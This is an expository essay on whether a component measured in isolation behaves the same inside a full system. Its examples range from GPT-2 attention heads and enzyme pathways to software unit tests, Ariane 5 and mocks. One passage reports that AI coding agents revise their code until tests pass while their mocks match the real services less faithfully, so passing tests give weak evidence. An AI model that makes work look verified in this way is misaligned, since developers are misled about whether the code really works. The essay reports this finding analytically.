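# Does a component's function measured in isolation hold inside the full running system?

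## Measuring a part alone and measuring it in place

Scientists and engineers learn much about complicated systems by studying the parts one at a time. A biochemist purifies an enzyme and times its reaction in a test tube. A programmer runs one module of a program on a few chosen inputs, and a language model researcher works out what one small piece of the network computes. Each of them measures a component in isolation, with the rest of the system absent, imitated or held fixed. They usually want to know how the component behaves in context, while the rest of the system runs normally. Measurements in isolation are often a good guide to behavior in context, but they are sometimes badly misleading, and researchers can't tell which from the measurement alone.

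*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes a particular kind of sentence. In a typical example, Mary and John go to a store and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The researchers traced the answer to three components, which they called name mover heads. Run by themselves, the heads copied names almost every time. The researchers also replaced what a single head sent directly to the output with what it would have sent for a sentence about other people. Doing this to any one of the three sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary", but removing all three at once reduced it by only 5%.

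The first two results make the heads look central to the task, while the last makes them look almost dispensable. All three are correct, but reconciling them requires some knowledge of how such a model works.

### What happens inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Each of the model's twelve layers reads this stream and adds its output to it, so an early layer's output is still there, mixed with later additions, when later layers read the stream.

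Each layer contains attention heads (twelve in GPT-2 small) and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information from one position to another. In each head, one pair of matrices determines which earlier positions it attends to, and a second pair determines what it writes after attending to them. The MLP transforms each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of coming next.

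To measure how well the model handles the Mary-and-John sentences, Wang and colleagues used the logit difference: the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56. Probabilities go with the exponential of the logits, so a gap of 3.56 amounts to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name over the wrong one. (The right name's own probability averaged only 49%, because many other words could also come next.)

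A head can affect the logits directly or through later components. Its output stays in the residual stream to the end, where the final matrix converts it into logits, and this contribution is its direct effect. Later components also take the stream as input and change their own outputs in response. The total effect includes these changes as well as the direct effect. Two of the three name movers are in layer 9, counting from zero, so two layers come after them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which runs its tests on the same set of heads, counts ten heads in those two layers that a change to the pair can reach.

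### Three experiments

Wang and colleagues tested three name mover heads in isolation. They took the residual stream at the position of a name, after the first MLP layer, and passed it through each head's output matrices as though the head were attending only to that name. They then converted the result into logits and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. For all three heads, it was there more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So if one of these heads attends to a name, it will promote that name. The test doesn't show whether the heads ever attend to names when the model runs, or whether the model's output depends on what they write.

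In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) tested how well a head's parameters alone predict what it does in the running model. For every head of six models, they used the output matrices to score each pair of input and output tokens. From these scores they rated how strongly the head carries out each of twenty operations, such as turning a country into its capital. They then ran the models and compared the ratings with the heads' actual outputs. The ratings predicted the heads' behaviour fairly well overall, but poorly for a few operations. In Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, the ratings correlated with behaviour in context at 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals. For turning a word into its last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when each head could attend only to the word itself, and 0.36 when it attended to the surrounding text as usual.

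The same survey also found 25 heads in GPT-2 small whose weights perform operations like those of the known name movers, though earlier analyses had not found them to play a part in the task. Many more heads can therefore copy a name than supply one in this task. Elhelo and Geva suggest that the additional heads may be used in other tasks.

Removing a part tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. In a neural network, the usual method is ablation, in which the experimenter replaces the component's output with another value and runs the rest of the model. The choice of replacement matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues used the average output over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little of the copying took over most of it. Researchers call this self-repair.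 The drop after a removal therefore measures how well the system works without the part, and it can be far smaller than the part's contribution before the removal.

A large drop also needs careful interpretation, since almost any damage will hurt a model. Elhelo and Geva controlled for this in a model called Pythia 12B. When they removed the heads that their ratings linked to capital cities, accuracy on questions about capitals fell from 97% to zero, but accuracy on unrelated control questions did not fall. Removing randomly chosen heads instead left accuracy on the capitals questions at 95%. This specificity makes it much more plausible that the capital-city heads, taken together, are necessary for the task.

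The remaining experiment, activation patching, replaces the component's output with its output from a different run. It tests something narrower than ablation does, namely how much the model's output depends on whatever differs between the two inputs. Wang and colleagues used a restricted form of it to find the name movers. They inserted a head's output from a sentence with other names, but only along routes to the logits that pass through no other attention head. (They counted routes through MLPs as direct, which is slightly looser than the strict definition.) Later heads still received the original signal, so they could not compensate as they could in the removal experiment, which explains the apparent conflict between the two results.

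*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes noising, which inserts activations from a corrupted input into a normal run, from denoising, which inserts normal activations into a corrupted run. Noising tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether the normal activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give opposite results for the same component.

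Suppose a component C produces the right answer only when both A and B carry the right information. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so both test as necessary. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, and an experimenter who ran only that test would conclude that A was irrelevant. Now suppose C needs the right information from only one of them. Denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising either one changes nothing because the other still supplies the information, so an experimenter who ran only the noising test would miss both. The name movers and their stand-ins are roughly an example of the second case.

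Automated searches for the parts responsible for a behaviour have the same problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains that if a search denoises components one at a time and drops those with no visible effect, it can keep only one member of an "A and B" pair. Which one it keeps depends on the order of testing. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) combines noising and denoising for this reason.

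Sufficiency in patching is also weaker than it sounds. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head, which brings "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron, which recognises the combination. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to restore the answer, but the neuron could not have produced that output without the head. The neuron is sufficient only given the earlier computation in the normal run, and only with the rest of the model in place to use its output.

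### Broad's problem

In *Mechanical explanation and its alternatives*, the philosopher Broad (1919) described the behaviour of a chemical compound as a function of its atoms, its structure and the state of its surroundings. He pointed out that ordinary chemistry had shown that the surroundings could vary a great deal with either no effect or a known one. But that finding covers only the surroundings chemists have tried. Inside a living organism, the compound's surroundings are the whole of the rest of the organism, which may lie far outside the tested range. In that case, Broad thought, nobody should be surprised if the compound showed "new and unexpected properties".

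Broad (1925) argues in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, a chapter of *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, that explaining a whole from its parts always requires two separate pieces of information: how the parts behave separately, and the law by which their behaviours combine. His example is a pair of taps filling a tank. Adding the flows measured from each tap alone may give the wrong total. If both taps draw on the same pipe, each delivers less when the other is open, so the parts have changed their behaviour. If one runs hot and the other cold, each may deliver as much as before, but the water changes volume on mixing, so simple addition is the wrong law.

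The shared pipe is a fair picture of the name movers. Close one tap and another runs harder.

Broad held that when people seem to predict a whole from its parts alone, they are relying on a "suppressed premise", the assumption that a rule of combination they found to work for other wholes will work for this one too. The assumption is safe for a clock, so someone who knows the mechanics of springs and wheels can predict what a clock will do without ever having seen one. But as far as Broad knew, the only way to find out how silver chloride behaves was to study silver chloride itself. Most people now think quantum theory can account for chemical bonds, which weakens that example, but the point about the suppressed premise does not depend on it.

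### Explaining the whole and predicting the part

Boogerd, Bruggeman and colleagues (2005), in *Emergence and Its Place in Nature*, noticed that Broad had treated two questions as one. What they call the vertical question is whether the behaviour of the whole follows from the behaviour of the parts as they act inside it. For living cells they answer yes without reservation, holding that everything a cell does has a mechanistic explanation. The horizontal question is whether one can predict how the parts will act inside the whole from how they act in simpler settings. They answer "sometimes not", and when such prediction is impossible, they call the resulting behaviour of the whole emergent.

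Whether a property counts as emergent then depends heavily on which settings count as simpler. If only parts in complete isolation count, nearly everything is emergent, because predicting even the weight of a sand heap from the weights of its grains requires knowing that weights add, which isolated grains don't show. If systems as complex as the target count, nothing is emergent, because the evidence already includes something close to the answer. Boogerd and colleagues therefore allow smaller wholes, including fragments of a pathway and artificial systems built in the laboratory, but exclude anything as complex as the original.

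Boogerd and colleagues also rule out measuring an enzyme's rate in a test tube filled with the relevant substances at the concentrations they have in the cell. The measured rate may well be right, but they count this as reconstruction because the concentrations had to come from the intact cell. Nothing about the enzyme by itself determines them.

Such a measurement depends on the accuracy of the earlier measurement of the whole, and it holds only for the state the whole was in at the time. The copying test on the name movers also depends on the whole model to a small degree, because it used a residual stream that the model's own first layer had processed. The test assumed that the head attends entirely to one name, whereas in the running model the name movers' attention to the right name averaged 0.59.

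Boogerd and colleagues show that prediction from simpler settings can fail outright, using a pathway in which one enzyme makes a substance X₁, a second turns X₁ into X₂, and a third uses up X₂. Each half of the pathway is stable on its own. If X₂ is held fixed, X₁ returns to its old level after a small disturbance, and X₂ does the same if X₁ is held fixed. The whole pathway is stable only if *ad* is greater than *bc*. Here *a* and *d*, both negative, are the effects of X₁ and X₂ on their own net production, *b* is the effect of X₂ on the net production of X₁, and *c* is the effect of X₁ on the net production of X₂. With the invented values *a* = *d* = −1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, *ad* is 1 and *bc* is 2, so a small disturbance to the whole pathway grows even though each half is stable.

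A sceptic can reply that the experimenter missed the instability by holding constant the variable that mattered. A biochemist could add X₂ to the first enzyme in a test tube, measure its effect and calculate the result. Boogerd and colleagues say that measurements on separate enzymes are enough, in principle, to determine everything a bacterium is capable of. That is hard to reconcile with calling the result unpredictable in principle, and the label seems to rest largely on their rule about which simpler settings are admissible.

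Malaterre (2009), in *Are self-organizing biochemical networks emergent?*, raises a related doubt and cites their paper among others that find emergence in biochemistry. Malaterre's test case is the random Boolean network, a crude model of genes that switch one another on and off. Each node is on or off, and at each step a randomly assigned logical rule sets its new value from the values of *K* other nodes. Simulations by the biologist Stuart Kauffman showed orderly behaviour when *K* was 2 or less and disorder when it was greater. Nobody had built that threshold into the model, and many people called it emergent.

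Yet Bernard Derrida and Yves Pomeau derived it in 1986 for a version of the network that redraws its rules and connections at every step. Each node feeds into *K* others on average. When a node flips, each of those others has an even chance of changing its value, so the number of altered nodes is multiplied by about *K*/2 at each step. The disturbance dies out below *K* = 2 and spreads above it. Malaterre concedes that the proofs for networks with fixed connections are less complete, but he concludes that such properties are at most "epistemically surprising" and that anyone who calls one emergent must prove that no derivation exists.

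Malaterre's argument only partly answers Boogerd and colleagues. They agree that the whole can be explained from the parts as they act within it, and he does not address their question about prediction from simpler settings. His example is also an easy one in Broad's terms, because a Boolean node comes with a complete table of its responses, so there are no untried surroundings in which it might do something new. An enzyme's responses are known only for the conditions that somebody has measured.

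A transformer's attention head is closer to the Boolean node. Anyone with its weights can compute its exact response to any input. The enzyme pathway's instability requires influence in both directions, so it has no counterpart within a single pass through a transformer, where influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones. There is therefore little reason to expect emergence in any deep sense. But the head's weights don't show which inputs the rest of the model will send it, or what later components will do with its output. These are ordinary facts, but finding them out requires running the model.

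### What a part can do and what it does

A component's capacity is what it would do given a particular input, and its role is what it contributes to something the whole system does. The philosopher Robert Cummins connected the two in 1975 by defining a part's role as the capacity of that part that helps explain a capacity of the system containing it. *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* (Craver, 2001) later developed this definition. Under this definition, a role is always relative to a system and to something the system does, so it can change even if the part itself does not.

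The name movers promote whatever name they attend to. In a normal run, four earlier heads send a signal that steers their attention away from "John", the name that occurs twice, so they promote "Mary", the right answer. When Wang and colleagues replaced that signal with one from an unrelated sentence, the name movers attended more to "John", giving the wrong answer more support, and the logit difference fell. Their copying matrices were the same in both runs, so the change in their effect came from the signal they received.

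Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the circuit (the set of components that carries out the task) in the larger GPT-2 medium. They concluded that part of it is a general procedure for copying from a list of options, not one specific to indirect objects. This is consistent with a component having a broad capacity and a role that depends on the task.

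Isolated tests of another group of heads in the original circuit correctly showed what the heads can do, but would have suggested the wrong role for them in the circuit. These are induction heads, which were already well known in 2022. When a token appears for the second time, they look up what followed it the first time and promote that as the next token. Wang and colleagues tested two such heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, and both did this. In the Mary-and-John task, however, the same two heads mainly pass later heads the earlier position of the repeated name.

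## Software modules: unit tests and the program around them

Software engineers have an advantage over people who study cells or language models, because they write the parts themselves and can run any module on any input. A unit test runs one module by itself, and an integration test runs several modules together. A module can still pass all its unit tests and fail inside the finished program. The tests may have missed some inputs that the program sends to the module, or replaced the rest of the program with a stand-in that behaves differently.

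### Testing a whole and testing its parts

Nobody can try every input, so testers need a rule, called an adequacy criterion, for deciding when they have tested enough. A common one is statement coverage, which is met once the tests together have run every statement that some input could reach.

*Axiomatizing software test data adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) proposed axioms that a good criterion for test adequacy should satisfy, two of which concern the relation between a program and its parts. In the notation used here, A(*T*, *P*) means that the test set *T* is adequate for the program *P*.

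The axiom of antidecomposition holds that adequate tests of a whole can be inadequate for one of its parts. In symbols, there are a program *P*, a part *Q* of it and a test set *T* such that A(*T*, *P*) is true and A(*T*′, *Q*) is false. Here *T*′ is the set of values that the variables have when the tests in *T* reach *Q*. A two-line program is enough to show it, with the second line as *Q*:

```
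x := x * x
if x < 0 then r := -1 else r := 1
```

The single test *x* = 3 satisfies statement coverage for the whole program. It runs the squaring and then `r := 1`, and no input can reach `r := -1` because squares are never negative. But *Q* on its own could receive a negative number, so an adequate test set for *Q* must also run `r := -1`. The test *x* = 3 is therefore inadequate for *Q*, since it passes *Q* only the value 9. *Properties of Criteria*, a set of University of Maryland course slides, gives a more realistic example, a program that reads two numbers and passes them to a general sorting routine. Tests of that program only run the routine on two numbers.

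The axiom of anticomposition goes the other way. There are programs *P* and *Q* and a test set *T* such that A(*T*, *P*) and A(*P*(*T*), *Q*) are both true, but A(*T*, *P*;*Q*) is false. *P*(*T*) is the set of values that *P* hands on when it runs the tests, and *P*;*Q* means running *P* and then *Q*. This time the first line is *P* and the second is *Q*:

```
if x > 0 then d := 0 else d := 1
if y > 0 then r := 1 / d else r := 0
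```

Two tests, one with *x* = 5 and *y* = −5 and the other with *x* = −5 and *y* = 5, take both branches of each line without an error. But the program divides by zero when *x* and *y* are both 5. Each line has two routes through it, so the whole program has four, and the tests took only two of them. These tests satisfy statement coverage but would fail a criterion that requires every route. Statement coverage can never satisfy this axiom, because tests that run every statement in both halves also run every statement in the whole program. *Properties of Criteria* states that the axiom is meant to eliminate criteria that make no provision for testing how pieces interact.

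Weyuker checked five existing criteria and found that only two satisfied all the axioms. In *Comments, with reply, on "Axiomatizing software test data adequacy" by E.J. Weyuker*, Zweben and Gourlay (1989) questioned whether the axioms were fundamental and whether Weyuker had stated them precisely enough. When they repeated the analysis with more consistent definitions, the testing strategies tended to do better. Weyuker rejected their arguments in a reply published with their comment.

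Small differences in definition do matter. The squaring example works only because statement coverage, as defined here, leaves out statements that no input can reach. If tests had to run every statement, no test set would be adequate for that program, and statement coverage would fail antidecomposition as well. But this dispute is about how to grade testing criteria, and whichever side is right, the second program still divides by zero after passing tests that ran every line of it.

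### The inputs a program actually sends

Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, accepted the two axioms as true but found them of little practical use. The axioms establish only that bad cases exist, not that they are typical. They also treat a component as a series of consecutive statements, which is not how programmers divide modern software, and they assume that testers meet their criterion completely, which testers rarely do.

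Rosenblum's alternative starts from the program that uses the module. Suppose a program contains a module *M* that it calls on some inputs but not on others. The relevant inputs to *M* are the values that the program passes to it in at least one possible run, and any other input *M* could accept is irrelevant to that program. A criterion such as statement coverage sorts *M*'s inputs into overlapping groups, one for each statement, containing the inputs that run that statement.

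In the ordinary sense, a test set for *M* is adequate if it includes at least one input from every group. Rosenblum calls it *adequate for* the program if it includes at least one relevant input from every group that contains one. Similarly, a set of integration tests, which run the whole program, is *adequate on M* if they make the program pass *M* at least one input from each of those groups.

Rosenblum's first theorem is that a test set can be adequate in the ordinary sense without being adequate for the program. For example, an invented module receives a whole number *n* and should return 100 divided by the absolute value of *n*, or 0 if *n* is 0. The condition in line 3 is wrong and should be *n* < 0.

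```
1   r := 0
2   if n > 0 then r := 100 / n
3   if n < 1 then r := -100 / n
```

The program around it counts the items in an order, which may be empty, so it never sends a negative number. The tester, who knows only the module, tries −5 and 4. (Lines 2 and 3 count as run only when their conditions hold.)

| Input *n* | Lines run | Does the program send it? | In the test set? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
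| −20 | 1, 3 | No | No | 5, correct |
| −5 | 1, 3 | No | Yes | 20, correct |
| 0 | 1, 3 | Yes | No | Division by zero |
| 4 | 1, 2 | Yes | Yes | 25, correct |
| 50 | 1, 2 | Yes | No | 2, correct |

The two tests run every line, and both give the right answer. But the only input this program can send to line 3 is 0, which the tester didn't try, so the module will fail on the first empty order.

The second theorem is the converse. If the program refused empty orders before calling the module, the single test *n* = 4 would be adequate for that program, even though the test never runs line 3. The mistake would do no harm until somebody reused the module elsewhere. Rosenblum also shows that a test set can meet its criterion for the whole program and still be inadequate for *M*, because its tests may reach *M* through only one group of inputs or not at all.

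These definitions are hard to apply because the developer of a module that many programs will use can't know all the inputs it will receive, and each new program may call for further tests. Rosenblum also acknowledges that thorough coverage may find many faults whatever the context, and cites experiments in support. A context-free test set is therefore often good enough, but its coverage score doesn't show when it isn't. Interpretability researchers who study an attention head on one narrow family of prompts are in a similar position to the tester who used −5 and 4.

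Rosenblum's model covers which inputs arrive but not how often. The computer scientist Dick Hamlet stressed that frequency matters when engineers calculate a system's reliability from that of its modules. Suppose the developers of module *B* test it on random inputs, one in a thousand of which is above 100. *B* always fails on those and never on the others, so they report a failure rate of 0.1%. An engineer then connects *B* to a module *A* that has passed all its own tests, and half of *A*'s outputs are above 100. *B* now fails half the time. Both sets of test results were correct, but combining them gives the wrong reliability for the system, because *A*'s outputs are not distributed like *B*'s test inputs.

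One remedy is for developers to divide a module's inputs into ranges and publish the failure rate for each range, along with how the module turns a mixture of inputs into a mixture of outputs. The system designer can then work out what mixture will reach each module and weight the published rates by it. For *B*, the rate is 0 for inputs up to 100 and 1 for inputs above 100. The developers' mixture gives 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1, or 0.1%, and *A*'s outputs give 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1, or 50%. The method works only if the failure rate is roughly uniform within each range. If *B* failed only on the number 101, its failure rate in the system would depend on how often *A* produced 101.

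### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. The inquiry board's report, published the following month, traced the loss to software that had worked on the earlier Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and motion. The designers of Ariane 5 had reused it almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for a while after lift-off so the crew could restart quickly if a countdown stopped at the last moment. The feature served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the designers left it in.

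The alignment code calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew too large, the conversion failed, and the reference system shut down. The backup unit had shut down a fraction of a second earlier because it was running the same software on the same motion. The main computer then read the reference system's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection.

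The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of failure and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that those values had physical limits or a large margin of safety. That reasoning was sound for Ariane 4. In Rosenblum's terms, the new rocket changed which inputs were relevant, so tests that were adequate for the old program were no longer adequate for the new one.

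The mistake went undetected for two reasons. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5 trajectory data out of the requirements for the reference system, so nobody tested the unit against the new trajectory. In simulations of the complete flight system, engineers replaced the unit with software that imitated its output, partly because they regarded the real one as already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the actual software with the actual trajectory, and it failed just as it had in flight.

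### Writing the assumptions down

In some cases engineers can infer how a whole will behave from separate facts about its modules, without testing the whole. To do so they give each module a contract with two parts. The assumption describes what the module needs from its surroundings, and the guarantee describes what it will deliver if it gets that. Writing {*A*} *P* {*G*} for "if *A* holds when *P* starts, *G* holds when it finishes", the rule for running one module after another is:

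from {*A*₁} *P* {*G*₁} and {*A*₂} *Q* {*G*₂}, if *G*₁ implies *A*₂, infer {*A*₁} *P*;*Q* {*G*₂}.

The rule applies only when the condition in the middle holds. In the division example above, the second line is safe on the assumption that *d* is not 0 whenever *y* is positive. The first line guarantees only that *d* is 0 or 1. That doesn't imply the assumption, so the two lines can't be combined under the rule, and an engineer who checks the contracts will find the fault without running a test. Broad's law of combination is a theorem here, and the engineer can check whether it applies.

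Modules that run at the same time need more care, because each may rely on the other. Suppose each of two modules guarantees that it will eventually send a message, assuming that the other eventually sends one. Each assumption matches the other module's guarantee, but it would be circular to conclude that any message will be sent, because both modules can wait forever without breaking either contract. A sound version of the rule requires each module to keep its guarantee at every step as long as the other has kept its own at all earlier steps. Then neither module can be the first to fail, so both guarantees hold at every step.

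In practice, specifications often contain contracts of the simpler kind. McGregor, in a column on testing components, recommends specifying each operation by constraints on its inputs and outputs. But a contract protects only against violations of the assumptions that somebody thought to include. When an assumption is missing, the guarantee looks unconditional, and comparing the contract with the surrounding program can't reveal the mismatch. The Ariane engineers had discussed their assumption about horizontal velocity, but the inquiry board found no justification for it in the source code. Stating the limit in the contract would have helped only if somebody had then compared it with the new trajectory.

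### Imitation surroundings

Most modules can't run alone because they call on a database, a payment service or some other module. A unit test therefore usually replaces these with substitutes called test doubles, much as a biochemist replaces the inside of a cell with a buffer solution. One kind, a stub, returns answers the programmer has set in advance. A mock also checks that the module called it correctly, and a fake is a simplified but working version of the real thing. In everyday use, programmers call all test doubles mocks.

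A good mock can reveal faults that are hard to see with the real service. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a module that charges a bank card and should retry, up to three times, only when the bank's service times out. The test replaces the bank with a mock that times out on the first call and approves the payment on the second. A correct module stops there, but a faulty one keeps looping and calls the bank a third time. Both report that the payment succeeded, so both would pass a test that checked only the result. The mock is set to expect exactly two calls, so the third reveals the fault.

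The same test assumes that the real bank reports a timeout the way the mock does. In contract terms, a mock is the module's assumption about its surroundings, written as code. A passing test confirms that the module meets its guarantee if the assumption is true. The test does not check the assumption, and the real service can change while the mock stays the same.

AI coding agents now write many of these tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.25 million commits (recorded changes to a project's code) from 2025 in 2,168 software projects that had set up a coding agent. Hora and Robbes identified agents' commits by the listed authors and co-authors, and new mocks by words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in the names used in test code. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

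Much of that gap may come from differences between projects. Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other contributors within the same project. In the 179 projects with at least 50 commits by agents, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else, a small effect. In the 282 less active projects, it was 27% for agents and 24% for everyone else, a negligible effect. The study also counted mocks without judging whether each was needed, so it doesn't answer the question in its title. Some mocking follows a project's instructions to agents. One project forbids mocking anything except the language model, while another tells agents to mock outside services.

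How closely the mocks resemble what they replace matters more than how many there are. Ning and colleagues built a benchmark of 165 test suites from Java and Python projects, each with reference mocks that people had written or checked. They removed the mocks, asked six language models and three coding agents to write new ones, and measured whether the tests passed and how closely the new mocks matched the reference ones. They scored the match using F1, which combines the share of generated items that were right with the share of reference items that were reproduced, and is 100% for a perfect match.

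All three agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the fair comparison is with that model working without an agent. On the Java tasks, the model alone produced passing tests 44% of the time, and the agents did so 71% to 89% of the time. However, the agents' mocks were no more faithful: the checks on how the module used its surroundings matched the reference at 70% for the model alone and at 57% to 67% for the agents.

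The contrast is sharper in the Python results. Tests written by one agent, mini-SWE-agent, passed 96% of the time, but the values its stubs returned matched the reference only 49% of the time. When the model worked alone, its tests passed less often (87%), but its stub values matched more often (64%). Giving the agents more time let them pass somewhat more tests but did not make their mocks more faithful. This is probably because an agent can run the tests and revise until they pass, and passing shows only that the mock and the module work with each other.

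These scores probably overstate the problem in everyday work. Ning and colleagues removed the real services' code from the agents' workspace to imitate cases where it isn't available, and an agent that can read that code should do better. A stub can also differ from the reference and still be a reasonable imitation. Even so, an agent's passing test is weak evidence that its mock behaves like the real service.

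*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) gives an example from a finished program. Weber built an application for grading exams, in which a language model proposes a score for each answer and the teacher accepts or changes it. An AI assistant wrote all the code. By July 2026 the program had about 9,000 lines and 804 automated tests, and Weber had used it to grade a real exam taken by 27 students.

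Four features passed the full set of tests and then failed in use. A document preview showed a security error because real browsers block the technique it relied on. Another feature silently produced nothing because a length limit cut off the language model's response. A third overwrote existing work whenever the model returned an empty response. The fourth failed because a plot from a student's notebook was too large for the real service to accept. Each failure occurred where the tests had replaced the browser or the model's interface with an imitation.

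In the most serious fault, which did not involve mocks, edits to one exam appeared in another because the code contained a hidden assumption about how it identified questions. Several hundred tests passed without catching this fault, which a person noticed while looking at the screen. Moving the program to a server exposed more hidden assumptions. The program needed a piece of software that was present on Weber's machine but missing from the list of things to install, so the export screen failed the first time anyone opened it on the server.

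This is one developer's account of one project, and Weber and colleagues chose incidents that had escaped the tests or changed how they worked. They don't count the mocked features that worked as expected, so the account can't show how often mocks give misleading results. It does show that a large set of passing tests can leave the same gap in many places if the tests share a mock.

Programmers can make a mock behave more like the real service by building it from recordings of that service's responses. But they must be able to run the real service to record it, and Ning and colleagues cite earlier research in which 83% of the tests with mocks used them because the real service was unavailable, unreliable or hard to set up.

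## Language-model parts outside the prompts they were studied on

Interpretability researchers can run the whole model, so they don't need mocks. But they choose the prompts, which determine what reaches each component. They often prefer a narrow set, such as the Mary-and-John sentences, with one right answer, one plausible wrong answer and little else that varies. If a component has a broad function, researchers see only the part that those prompts elicit, and they can easily mistake it for the whole.

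### One neuron, several concepts

A common way to guess what a neuron stands for is to collect the sentences that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this with several collections of text on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Neuron 221 seemed to stand for different concepts depending on whether the sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia or books. The neurons they examined showed about 2.5 distinct patterns each, on average, so using a single collection would have given a misleadingly simple answer.

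They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the datasets. BERT represents text as points in a space with many dimensions, where nearby points tend to have similar meanings. Each dataset contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences. The sentences that activate a neuron most lie furthest in a certain direction, and within one dataset these are often close together. They will then have something in common whether or not the neuron represents it.

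If you inferred the meaning of "north" from the northernmost places on a list, an Italian list would suggest Alpine villages and a Scottish one would suggest fishing ports. Interpretations of a model's parts can likewise depend on the dataset, so Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to check theirs on more than one.

### From negative name mover to copy suppression

Wang and colleagues also found two heads in GPT-2 small that worked against the right answer, which they called negative name movers. One of them, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10), attended to names as the name movers do but lowered those names' logits. When the researchers replaced what it sent directly to the output, the logit difference rose. They speculated that the two heads help the model hedge, so that its loss is lower when it guesses wrong.

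The label was accurate for those sentences, but it didn't explain why training would produce a head that lowers the probability of correct answers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained much of this by examining what L10H7 does on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text.

Take the phrase "All's fair in love and". Components in earlier layers predict that the next word will be "love", a word already in the text. L10H7 detects that prediction and attends back to the earlier "love". It then writes to the output in a way that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". In the Mary-and-John sentences the same thing happens to "Mary", except that there the repeated word is the right answer. The head doesn't suppress it enough to change the model's choice. (It also plays a part in self-repair, since removing the name movers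 leaves it with less to suppress.)

The account held up fairly well on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect, and 80% of the sample fitted all three steps. They also calculated from the weights alone what the head would write if it attended to a single token. For 85% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most. When the head attended strongly to a token in running text, the same was true 78% of the time, so the test in isolation predicted what the head writes well.

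The isolated measurement was a worse guide to when the head attends. When the researchers gave the head an artificial input containing only a prediction of one token, it matched that token to itself more strongly than to any other for 96% of the vocabulary. But when they recomputed the head's attention on real text from such predictions alone, they recovered only 25% of its effect. Allowing for related words and fitting a correction for each token raised this to 61%. Most of the worst failures involved capitalised words, and the researchers think their simplified rule was missing cases of copy suppression there, not that the head was doing another job.

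To measure how much of the head's behaviour they had explained, they deleted everything it does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered each token's own logit. They then calculated

share explained = 1 − *D*(copy suppression only) / *D*(head removed),

where *D* is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities move from their normal values. "Head removed" means replacing the head's direct contribution to the output with its average. The share came to 76.9%.

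The same procedure gave more than 50% for many other heads in the last three layers, although L10H7 scored highest, so an account can score above 50% on a head it describes wrongly. L10H7 makes nearly as many predictions worse as it makes better, so the result also depends on whether improvements on some tokens can cancel harm on others. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's average effect on the model's prediction error if they can, but only 45% if they can't.

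Even so, copy suppression is a much better description than "negative name mover", and it covers other tasks too. On repeated sequences of random tokens, L10H7 does the reverse of an induction head, making the model less likely to predict the token that followed last time. Researchers who knew only that task might have called it an anti-induction head. McDougall and colleagues found that removing its direct effect changes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, so the guess about hedging may have been partly right. They leave open why such heads form.

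In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher et al. studied attention heads that appeared to promote true facts when the prompt contradicted those facts. The heads turned out to suppress copying in general, and strengthening them could also suppress a correct fact.

### How common is this?

L10H7 is unusual in having one main role. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) surveyed GPT-2 small's 144 heads using a second network trained to split their outputs into more interpretable features. The ten leading features were all closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two things. The estimate is rough because a person has to decide which features are related and may miss an abstract link.

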